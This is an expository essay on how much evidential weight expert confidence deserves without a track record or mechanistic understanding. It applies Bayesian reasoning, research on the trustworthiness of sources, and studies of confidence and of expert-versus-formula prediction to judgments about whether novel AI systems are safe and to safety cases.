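# Why expert confidence loses evidential weight without a track record or an understanding of mechanism

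## What makes an expert's confidence count as evidence?

Expert judgment is an expert's conclusion that goes beyond what the available data and calculations establish. Regulators, courts and companies rely on it when they must decide before the evidence is complete. The expert usually says how confident they are in the conclusion, in words or as a probability. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much weight a listener should give that confidence. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers release systems whose behaviour nobody can fully test in advance, and somebody has to judge whether those systems are safe.

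Suppose three people each say they are 95 percent sure of something. A weather forecaster says it will rain tomorrow, and has made thousands of earlier forecasts that were each checked against the rain gauge. An engineer says a new bridge will sag by less than four centimetres under a full load of lorries, having calculated this from the dimensions of the girders and the stiffness of the steel. An assessor (a person who judges whether an AI system is safe or what it can do) says a new model, unlike any before it, cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The assessor has run some tests and formed a strong impression.

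All three give the same number, but a sensible listener would not treat the statements alike.

### What stands behind the number

The forecaster has a track record, meaning past judgments that someone has scored against known outcomes. Weather services have unusually good track records. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programmes in which forecasters gave their own probabilities for rain and temperature, and concluded that forecasters can do this reliably. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts against readings from 734 weather stations.

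A track record also shows which of a source's forecasts to discount. Bickel and Kim (2008) found in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* that the channel's near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 percent matched the frequency of rain well, but its forecasts above 90 percent did not. That record gave viewers a reason not to take a forecast of 95 percent at face value.

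People can use a weather forecaster's track record without knowing meteorology. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives the example of an eclipse. Only people with special knowledge can say today whether one will be visible in Santa Fe on a given date next century, but anyone there on that date can check.

The engineer has no track record with this bridge, which has not yet carried traffic, but does have mechanistic understanding. This means knowing the parts and processes that produce a system's behaviour well enough to predict it in new conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional safety engineering similarly. Designers work to precise specifications, the components behave in well-understood ways, and the same inputs produce the same outputs.

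These two grounds for trusting an expert are connected, since the engineer believes the figures for steel because people have tested a lot of it. But an expert can have one without the other. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how.

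The assessor has shown neither a track record nor an understanding of mechanism, which leaves only the feeling of being sure. Kahneman and Klein conclude that this feeling is a poor sign of accuracy. It often depends on how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can leave people very confident. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. He kept that feeling even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

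### Calibration and discrimination

An expert's confidence can correspond to being right in two ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the expert is right, so nine in ten claims made at 90 percent confidence are true. Discrimination is the ability to give different verdicts on cases that differ, such as safe and dangerous systems. People tend to ask about calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated expert can be useless without discrimination.

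An invented example shows how. Take 1,000 AI systems, of which 950 are safe and 50 are dangerous.

- Assessor A says "95 percent sure it is safe" about every one of them. A is perfectly calibrated, and would have said the same thing about all 50 dangerous systems.
- Assessor B says 99 percent about 900 systems, 891 of which are safe, and 59 percent about the other 100, 59 of which are safe. B is perfectly calibrated too, but has put 41 of the 50 dangerous systems into a group that any careful buyer would look at again.
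- Assessor C says 70 percent about every safe system and 40 percent about every dangerous one. C's calibration is bad, since everything at 70 percent is safe and nothing at 40 percent is, yet C separates the two kinds without a single mistake.

Forecasters often sum up such records with the Brier score. They write 1 for a claim that proved true and 0 for one that proved false, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the claims. Lower is better. The score splits exactly into a term for how hard the task was, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling cases apart:

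| Assessor | Difficulty of the task | Penalty for poor calibration | Credit for telling cases apart | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| B | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0331 |
| C | 0.0475 | 0.0935 | 0.0475 | 0.0935 |

C gets the worst score of the three, but a listener who has C's record should still prefer C, because they can easily read C's "70 percent" as "safe" and "40 percent" as "dangerous". No such translation would make A's numbers useful. Without the record, a listener could not translate C's numbers either, and would notice only that C never sounds very sure.

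Real forecasts can also be stronger on one of these properties than the other. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, an analysis of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service, found the samples relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination. Bickel and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain, about 22 percent in their Weather Service data, is calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

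They also found that most of the Weather Service's probabilities were not well calibrated by their strict test, which is a reason not to idealise the forecaster in the opening example. This is partly because the sample was large enough for the test to catch small errors. Three-day forecasts for the warm half of the year gave an average 16 percent chance of rain, but rain fell 22 percent of the time. The forecasts were still useful. In the cool season, next-day forecasts had a squared error 47 percent lower than always quoting the average chance of rain would have produced.

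### Which past cases count

A good record on one kind of question may be weak evidence of accuracy on another. Applying a record therefore means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that an analyst considers similar enough to the present one to be informative about it. No rule determines the right class. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a car insurer might use all the drivers in a customer's city, then narrow the class by age or type of car.

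A claim that a source has a good record needs to specify what kind of prediction the record covers, even within weather forecasting. Forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail, and Kahneman and Klein think professional skill is normally uneven in this way. The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for the next day were useful, but its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which its human forecasters left to the computer, were worse than quoting the average. Narayanan and Kapoor give the extreme example of a forecaster who has been highly accurate about elections and then announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We shouldn't expect the forecaster's skill with elections to carry over to that prediction.

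### Safety cases, and where opinion enters them

Expert confidence can bear directly on a decision to release an AI system through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries in which accidents kill people. In Britain, a fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil and gas came later. The Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in July 1988, and the first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are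 Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018).

Before safety cases, a company in these industries typically showed that it had followed the design rules. Critics objected that following rules did not make anyone examine the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the four parts of a safety case: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

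Buhl and colleagues propose the method for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In their illustration, a developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million. Because no test of a model measures this chance directly, the developer lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests the model, and argues that it stays below every threshold.

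Expert opinion fills the gaps in this chain. No experiment by itself fixes how much skill at, say, virology is too much, so in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues the developer consults experts to draw these lines. Someone must also decide whether a test measures the ability that matters, and specialists disagree about this. If a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards, tries and fails, the result is reassuring only if there is reason to think the team was capable and well motivated, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). The developer also has to guess at a margin for the better prompts and tools that users will find after release. Sometimes opinion is itself the evidence, in the form of interviews or a survey, as when Anthropic surveyed its own staff about its model Claude Opus 4.6. Finally, a reviewer has to judge whether the whole chain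 is good enough.

Some of this happens with bridges too, but an argument that a bridge is safe can draw on more design knowledge. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers argue mostly from tests on the finished model, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing only one step among many. They want AI developers to work the same way. Lee and colleagues explain that this is hard because developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do.

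### The argument

The case against taking the assessor's 95 percent at face value has three premises.

1. An expert's confidence is evidence for a claim only so far as confidence of that kind tends to go with being right.
2. Two things can show that it does: a validated track record on similar questions, or mechanistic understanding of the system in question.
3. A novel AI system may supply neither.

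When an expert has neither a track record nor an understanding of the mechanism, their confidence therefore gives a listener little reason to move far towards their view. The assessor may well be right, and the test results still count as evidence.

Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, two philosophers whom Goldman discusses, dispute the premise that confidence needs a link with truth. They hold that a bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker's reliability. Goldman does not try to refute them, but he observes that what a hearer learns about a speaker can strengthen or destroy that reason. For example, someone with closed eyes may believe a bystander who is calling out the colours of passing cars, until they look up and see that the bystander is blindfolded. Default trust also doesn't help when experts contradict one another, and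 AISI reports that researchers disagree widely about how likely frontier AI is to cause severe harm and how well particular safety methods work.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for trusting an expert: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, credentials, freedom from bias, and track record, which he thinks may be the best. The first four do not obviously supply a link between confidence and truth beyond those supplied by track record and an understanding of mechanism. If a listener can follow an argument and check it, the argument itself is the evidence, and the expert's confidence adds little. Credentials and agreement count as evidence if the people who grant the credentials, or who agree, are themselves reliable, which raises the same question about them. Freedom from bias removes a reason for doubt without showing any skill.

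The premise most open to dispute is that a novel AI system gives an assessor neither a track record nor an understanding of mechanism to rely on. Novelty is a matter of degree, and a new model may share much of its design and training with predecessors that assessors have spent years testing. AISI calls experience with safety cases for less capable models "helpful but insufficient" for much more advanced ones, which leaves open how helpful it is. Understanding also comes in degrees. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even developers lacked a mechanistic understanding of their systems, and Lee and colleagues said much the same of large neural networks in 2026, but a narrow claim about a model might require only a limited understanding of it. How much weight the assessor's 95 percent confidence deserves therefore depends on how far the new model departs from earlier ones and whether anybody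 ever scored the assessor's verdicts on those.

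## How far should a listener trust an expert of unknown reliability?

When an assessor says they are 95 percent sure something is safe, the listener still has to decide how much to change their own estimate. One approach from statistics is to treat the statement like a signal from an instrument. A smoke alarm is evidence of a fire because alarms go off much more often when there is a fire than when there isn't. An alarm that went off at random would not be evidence of a fire, even if it were loud.

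### The statement as evidence

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence carries no weight. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

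Suppose a listener is 90 percent sure that a new AI system is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. A reliable expert then examines the system and calls it safe. This expert calls 95 percent of safe systems safe, but only 5 percent of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the original odds by 19 gives 171 to 1, so the listener should now be about 99.4 percent sure that the system is safe.

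Now suppose the expert is uninformative and says "safe" 90 percent of the time, whether or not the system is safe. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener's confidence that the system is safe should stay at 90 percent. Because most systems are safe, this expert is still right 82 percent of the time, which may sound respectable next to the reliable expert's 95 percent.

Experts often give a probability rather than a verdict. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, offered what the paper's abstract calls the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with Bayesian probability. In this approach, the listener treats the expert's number as an observation to interpret, asking how likely this expert would be to say "95 percent" if the system were safe and how likely if it were dangerous.

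Those questions are hard to answer for every number an expert might say. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris derived a shortcut for a calibrated expert, which is to multiply the expert's probability for each outcome by your own and rescale the results so they add up to one. In the running example, "safe" gets 0.90 × 0.95 and "dangerous" gets 0.10 × 0.05, which gives 99.4 percent for "safe" after rescaling. This matches the result for the reliable expert above, because multiplying treats the expert's stated odds of 19 to 1 as a likelihood ratio of 19.

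That reading is badly wrong if the expert also knew that nine in ten such systems are safe and had already allowed for it in saying 95 percent. The expert's examination then only moved the odds from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1, a ratio of about 2.1, and a listener who multiplies their own odds by the expert's 19 to 1 counts the same background fact twice. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) made the related objection that Morris's rule gives listeners no way to express how much their assessment and the expert's depend on each other, and that a listener who calibrates the expert properly still has to do the difficult work Morris had hoped to avoid.

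Other assumptions about the expert lead to other formulas. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed that Bayes' rule can also lead to a weighted average of the listener's probability and the expert's. With equal weights, 90 and 95 percent average to 92.5 percent, which leaves a 7.5 percent chance of danger. That is about thirteen times the 0.6 percent given by the earlier formula for the same two probabilities. The listener needs to know something about the expert to choose between the formulas.

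### When the listener cannot tell which kind of expert is speaking

A listener rarely has figures like 95 and 5 percent for a particular expert. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003) proposed a simple model for such cases, in which a source is either reliable or unreliable and the listener assigns a probability to each. In the basic version, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports at random, regardless of the truth. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, stress that such a model represents what the listener knows about the source, which may differ from how the source really behaves. A listener who has no way to tell that an expert is superb should therefore give the expert's report only a little weight.

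If the listener thinks the two experts from the example are equally likely to be speaking, the chance *r* that the expert is reliable is 50 percent. The expert then calls a safe system "safe" 92.5 percent of the time, halfway between 95 and 90, and a dangerous system "safe" 47.5 percent of the time, halfway between 5 and 90. A verdict of "safe" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.95 and should raise the listener's confidence that the system is safe from 90 to about 94.6 percent.

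| Chance that the expert is reliable (*r*) | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Chance that the system is safe | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1.95 | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 19 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

If the listener is equally likely to hear from the reliable expert or the uninformative one, the ratio falls from 19 to less than 2, much more than the halving one might expect. The drop is so large because the uninformative expert gives nearly all the false reassurance. Of the 47.5 percent of dangerous systems that get a clean verdict, 45 points come from the uninformative expert and 2.5 from the reliable one.

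A verdict of "dangerous" from the same expert is much stronger evidence than a verdict of "safe". With *r* at 50 percent, the expert calls a dangerous system "dangerous" 52.5 percent of the time and a safe one "dangerous" 7.5 percent of the time. The verdict is therefore seven times as likely if the system is dangerous, and it should lower the listener's confidence in safety from 90 percent to about 56 percent. An uninformative expert who nearly always says "safe" seldom says "dangerous", so that verdict probably came from someone who can tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

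### A ceiling on reassurance

The model also sets an upper limit on how reassuring an unknown expert can be. Make the reliable kind of expert perfect, so that they say "safe" about every safe system and no dangerous one. Let the unreliable kind say "safe" about everything. A safe system then always gets the verdict "safe". A dangerous system gets it only when the expert is unreliable, which has probability 1 − *r*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

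1 / (1 − *r*)

and if the reliable kind of expert ever makes mistakes, it is lower. The same limit follows from the formula that Haenni and Hartmann give for the Bovens and Hartmann model, if the unreliable source always gives a positive report. With *r* at 10 percent the ratio cannot exceed 1.11, with *r* at 50 percent it cannot exceed 2, and with *r* at 90 percent it cannot exceed 10.

An expert can make a listener very sure of a system only if the listener is already very sure that the expert is reliable. Going from 90 to 99 percent sure of the system takes a likelihood ratio of 11, which requires the listener to be at least 91 percent sure of the expert beforehand. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent takes a ratio of 111, which requires the listener to be more than 99 percent sure of the expert.

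The limit is looser if unreliable experts don't always say "safe". With *r* at 50 percent, the best possible ratio is 3 if they say it half the time regardless of the truth, and 11 if they say it a tenth of the time. Reassurance is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from someone who rarely gives it. But when an adviser's client wants to release a product, it may be more realistic to assume that an unreliable adviser would nearly always say "safe".

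The expert can get past the ceiling by speaking more strongly only if unreliable experts would hesitate to speak that strongly. Here is the running example again, with each "safe" verdict split into a strong version and a mild one. The figures are invented, but they add up to the same totals as before.

| Statement | Reliable expert, safe system | Reliable expert, dangerous system | Uninformative expert, any system | Likelihood ratio with *r* at 50% |
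|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly safe" | 20% | 0% | 60% | 1.33 |
| "Probably safe" | 75% | 5% | 30% | 3.0 |
| "Dangerous" | 5% | 95% | 10% | 0.14 |

Reliable experts in this example never say "certainly safe" about a dangerous system. Even so, hearing it should raise the listener's confidence that a system is safe only from 90 to about 92 percent, because most of the experts who say it would say it about any system. Hearing "probably safe" should raise that confidence to about 96 percent. The ceiling of 1/(1 − *r*) applies to any statement that unreliable experts make at least as often as reliable experts make it about safe systems, which includes "certainly safe" here. Reliable experts say "probably safe" about safe systems more often than unreliable experts say it, so its ratio can exceed 2.

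A listener learns nothing more when an expert merely repeats an opinion, because the expert hasn't checked it again. Haenni and Hartmann describe a source that does become more reliable with repetition, the Miller-Rabin test, which computers use to check whether a number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes a single run at most a quarter of the time. Each run uses a new random choice, so the chance that such a number passes ten runs is less than one in a million.

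Evidence about *r*, the probability that the expert is reliable, does raise the ceiling. The verdict itself supplies almost none. A listener who puts *r* at 50 percent and then hears "safe" should lower it to 49 percent, because reliable and unreliable experts say "safe" about equally often. Past verdicts with known outcomes can supply more, depending on the verdict and the outcome. In the running example, starting from 50 percent, one correct "safe" verdict raises *r* to only 51 percent, and ten raise it to 63 percent. One correct "dangerous" verdict raises it to 90 percent, and one "safe" verdict on a system that turned out to be dangerous cuts it to 5 percent.

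Independent second opinions can also raise the ceiling. If two experts each have a ceiling of 2, and neither their reliability nor their mistakes have a common cause, together they can reach 4. Ten such experts can pass 1,000. But the ceiling stays at 2 if all ten rely on the same test, and they are all reliable when the test is sound but all say "safe", whether or not that is true, when it is unsound.

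Goldman proves a similar point using the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds no evidence to the guru's word. Agreement also adds nothing when a second person agrees with the first only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, if they are just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Agreement counts only if the second person had some chance of catching a mistake, for example by running their own experiment or checking the first person's reasons for flaws.

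### How far to trust a stranger

This leaves open what *r* should be when the listener knows nothing about the speaker. We can read a long-running dispute in philosophy, somewhat loosely, as being about that starting value.

David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses because we have found by experience that what people say usually matches the facts. On this view, a speaker deserves as much trust as the record of similar speakers supports. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them and learn caution later from experience. C. A. J. Coady revived Reid's view in *Testimony* (1992). Goldman explains that philosophers adopt this view because Hume's seems unworkable in practice. Nobody has personally checked enough of what other people have said to infer that testimony is generally reliable. If trust requires such checking, we seem to have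 no right to most of what we believe, including our own dates of birth.

In the model, Hume would base *r* for a stranger on evidence about speakers of that kind, while Reid and Coady would start with a high *r* and lower it when something goes wrong. This translation is loose because most of these philosophers asked when a belief is justified and didn't put a number on it.

Goldman thinks Hume's view may be defensible. A small child mostly hears people talk about things in plain sight, such as a furry cat or a toy under the piano. The child can see the cat and can see that the speaker is looking at it. This might be enough for the child to learn that people generally talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't press this suggestion very hard, but it gives a reason to trust everyday testimony, and we can ask whether that reason also applies to a forecast about a new AI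 system.

Childhood experience with statements about cats and toys is little help in judging how often expert forecasts about new situations are true. Someone who says the bus has gone was standing at the stop, and anyone who doubts it can wait and see. But someone who says a new model will be safe once millions of people use it is predicting something nobody has seen yet. If the forecast is wrong, the error may take years to surface, or nobody may ever connect it with the forecast.

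Burge and Foley, who also defend default trust, can reply that their principle never depended on that sort of experience. But Burge's version makes an exception when there are stronger reasons not to accept a claim. Learning that the speaker was in no position to know is surely one of those reasons, as in Goldman's case of the blindfolded bystander at the roadside. An AI assessor has run some tests, so it is more like a bystander who watched the road for a minute and now describes the whole day's traffic.

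A stronger reply is that people often rightly believe forecasts about new things. Hardly anyone checks an engineer's calculations before driving over a new bridge, for example. But drivers have good evidence about engineers, since they have crossed hundreds of bridges and none fell down. Foley would call the engineer's authority derivative, because it rests on reasons for thinking that the engineer is well placed to know, whereas fundamental authority needs no such reasons. The example therefore doesn't show that a forecaster in a field without successful forecasts deserves the same trust.

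A listener can still trust AI assessors by default, but in fewer cases. If an assessor says "I gave the model 400 tasks and it failed every one," they are reporting what they saw, and a listener with no reason to suspect lying or carelessness can accept it. If the assessor adds "So it cannot do this kind of work," they are making a forecast. The listener can reasonably put *r* at 99 percent for the first statement and 30 percent for the second, even though the same person made both.

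Even if a listener follows Reid and generously starts with 90 percent trust in a complete stranger, the table above gives a likelihood ratio of 7, which leaves a 1.6 percent chance that the system is dangerous. That risk may be acceptable for many purposes, but regulators require a far lower one for a nuclear plant.

### What a novice can find out

Starting values matter less if the listener can find out more. Goldman's five kinds of evidence (arguments, agreement, credentials, freedom from bias and track record) are meant for a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. In the model, each kind of evidence can help the listener learn about *r*, or about what an unreliable expert would have said.

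An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check them. But if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. This is evidence about the experts even if the novice can't follow the answers. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A quick, smooth answer raises *r* only to the extent that people who don't know the subject find it hard to give one.

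If experts who have proved themselves train others or vouch for them, as they do by granting credentials, a novice can reasonably infer that the others are good too. Goldman thinks a few verified track records can support trust in a much larger group in this way. In a young field, though, there may be nobody with a verified record to train or vouch for the rest.

Information about an expert's interests is often the easiest kind to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that compared reports on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

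If both groups studied similar drugs and the nonprofit reports were all correct, 62 percent of the drugs deserved to avoid an unfavourable conclusion. In the company reports, 95 percent avoided one. Even if these included every deserving drug, they must also have included about 87 percent of the undeserving ones. The absence of an unfavourable conclusion in a company report would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.15. Both assumptions are generous to the nonprofits, and companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so the true ratio could well be higher.

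Goldman admits that novices can seldom get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right. Goldman's overall verdict on the novice's position is mixed, while *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It accepts that novices have very little hope of settling an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, and argues that philosophers should also give up on Goldman's alternative, in which novices assess the experts.

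### What listeners do with confidence

Psychologists have tested how listeners respond to confidence in practice, mostly on students.

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students judged two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser estimated the probability that each stock in a set would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. An earlier Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), says that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers called the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

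Students in all three experiments tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the third, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Similar attitudes appear outside the laboratory. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* reports a representative survey of Americans in which 37.1 percent agreed that the testimony of one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict a defendant. All 16 memory experts who answered the same question disagreed. The paper explains that a person is more likely to be right when they feel more confident than usual, but that comparing confidence between people is much less informative, because some people sound surer than others about everything. A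 listener can therefore learn something from a change in an expert's tone only if they know how that expert normally talks.

People trust a confident speaker less when the speaker turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first of their two experiments, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness got a detail wrong, saying the thief left an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness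 more credible when there was one.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness at first. Then they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though only the confident one had been sure about it, and they switched to believing the uncertain one.

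MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later work that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then rely on that evidence. Using this evidence seems to take some effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on how preschoolers choose whom to trust, describes an experiment in which two witnesses each got one thing right and one thing wrong. One witness had been confident both times, and the other only when right. Adults generally preferred the second witness, but those who had been given something else to keep in mind preferred the first, as did five- and six-year-olds.

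Some people are wary of strong claims even when they know of no error. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though this effect disappears when high certainty is possible. These people respond as if they had the "certainly safe" table in mind.

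So listeners may do reasonably well if they can see the speaker's errors and badly otherwise. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this directly in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Each participant had an adviser and estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a prize draw that rewarded accuracy. The researchers set the adviser's confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers were 95 percent sure on average, and unconfident ones 30 percent. Accurate advisers were right about five photographs in a row, and inaccurate ones were wrong about all five.

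In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated the confident adviser more credible than the unconfident one when the advice was accurate (4.00 against 3.67) and less credible when it was inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). They changed their own estimates mainly according to the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference.

In the second study, which had 377 participants, those who got no feedback moved 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60 percent of the way towards an unconfident adviser's. The adviser's accuracy made no difference, since they had no way to judge it. They rated the confident and accurate adviser more cautiously than people who had seen that adviser's results (3.54 against 4.41), but they followed the advice just as closely as those people did.

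Relying on confidence like this can be reasonable. Sah and colleagues note that confidence often went along with accuracy in earlier experiments, where advisers were free to express whatever confidence they felt. But many professional advisers earn their money when people take their advice, whether or not it's right, so they have a reason to sound sure.

A third group in the second study could get feedback on the adviser's accuracy by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. Only 35 percent of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53 percent of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to seek the evidence they needed to judge whether to trust it. Those who never got feedback moved 83 percent of the way towards a confident adviser and 42 percent towards an unconfident one. Among those who did get feedback, the figures were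 67 and 68 percent. However, people chose whether to get feedback, so it may not fully explain the difference.

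## How accurate is unaided expert judgment where it has been measured?

Someone who can't check a particular expert's accuracy can still look at how accurate experts in general have been when researchers tested them. Psychologists have run well over a hundred such tests, many of which compared experts with a simple formula.

Clinical and statistical prediction both start from facts about a case, such as test scores, interview notes and past behaviour. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs these facts in their head, sometimes after talking to colleagues. Statistical prediction combines them using a fixed rule, which may be as simple as adding up a few scores. "Clinical" comes from the psychologists in the early studies, but researchers also use it for judgments by admissions committees, loan officers and managers who hire staff.

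### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and those of statistical formulas. The outcomes included success at college and violent behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they had only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians concentrated on the individual and ignored how common the outcome was.

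Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formula was better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The clinicians therefore did at least as well as the formula in 73 studies, just over half. Kaufmann and Wittmann note in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) that Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar conclusion about counselling. The 2006 review covered 67 studies, and in its most stringent sample the formulas were 13 percent more accurate.

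Experts do no better when they know the setting well. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared expert judgment with a formula in 25 samples of workers and students. The experts were familiar with the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

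| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The most recent reviews disagree. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments about who would offend. Scored risk tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately than unaided judgment did.

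Clinicians did better in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024), a review of 41 studies that compared them with formulas at predicting patients' outcomes. It measured discrimination by how often a patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than one who did not, which guessing would achieve 50 percent of the time. The median was 73 percent for formulas and 71 percent for clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 47 percent showed no significant difference, 28 percent favoured clinicians and 25 percent formulas.

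The formulas were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration. This is weak evidence, because the review rated 39 of its 41 studies as having a high risk of bias. Still, it suggests that a doctor may be good at judging which of two patients is in more danger but worse at judging how much danger either is in. Someone who hears a doctor give a probability for a single patient needs the doctor to be good at the second task.

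### Why formulas win

In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used personality tests from 861 patients, each with an independent diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Each test gave 11 scores, and 29 clinicians used them to judge which diagnosis each patient had. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician tended to give each score, then built a formula that applied those weights to new cases.

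*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports on formulas that each summarized one clinician's habits of judgment. In 26 out of 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. This is probably because people are inconsistent. A clinician may give a score a lot of weight for one patient and little for the next without a good reason, while the formula weights it the same way every time.

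Psychologists describe this with an equation called the lens model:

accuracy = *G* × *E* × *S* + *C* × √(1 − *S*²) × √(1 − *E*²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. *E* is how well the best possible weighting of the facts predicts the outcome. *G* is how closely the expert's usual weighting agrees with the best one, and *S* is how consistently the expert applies their usual weighting. *C* is insight that no such weighting captures, and it is positive if the expert's departures from their usual weighting tend to be in the right direction.

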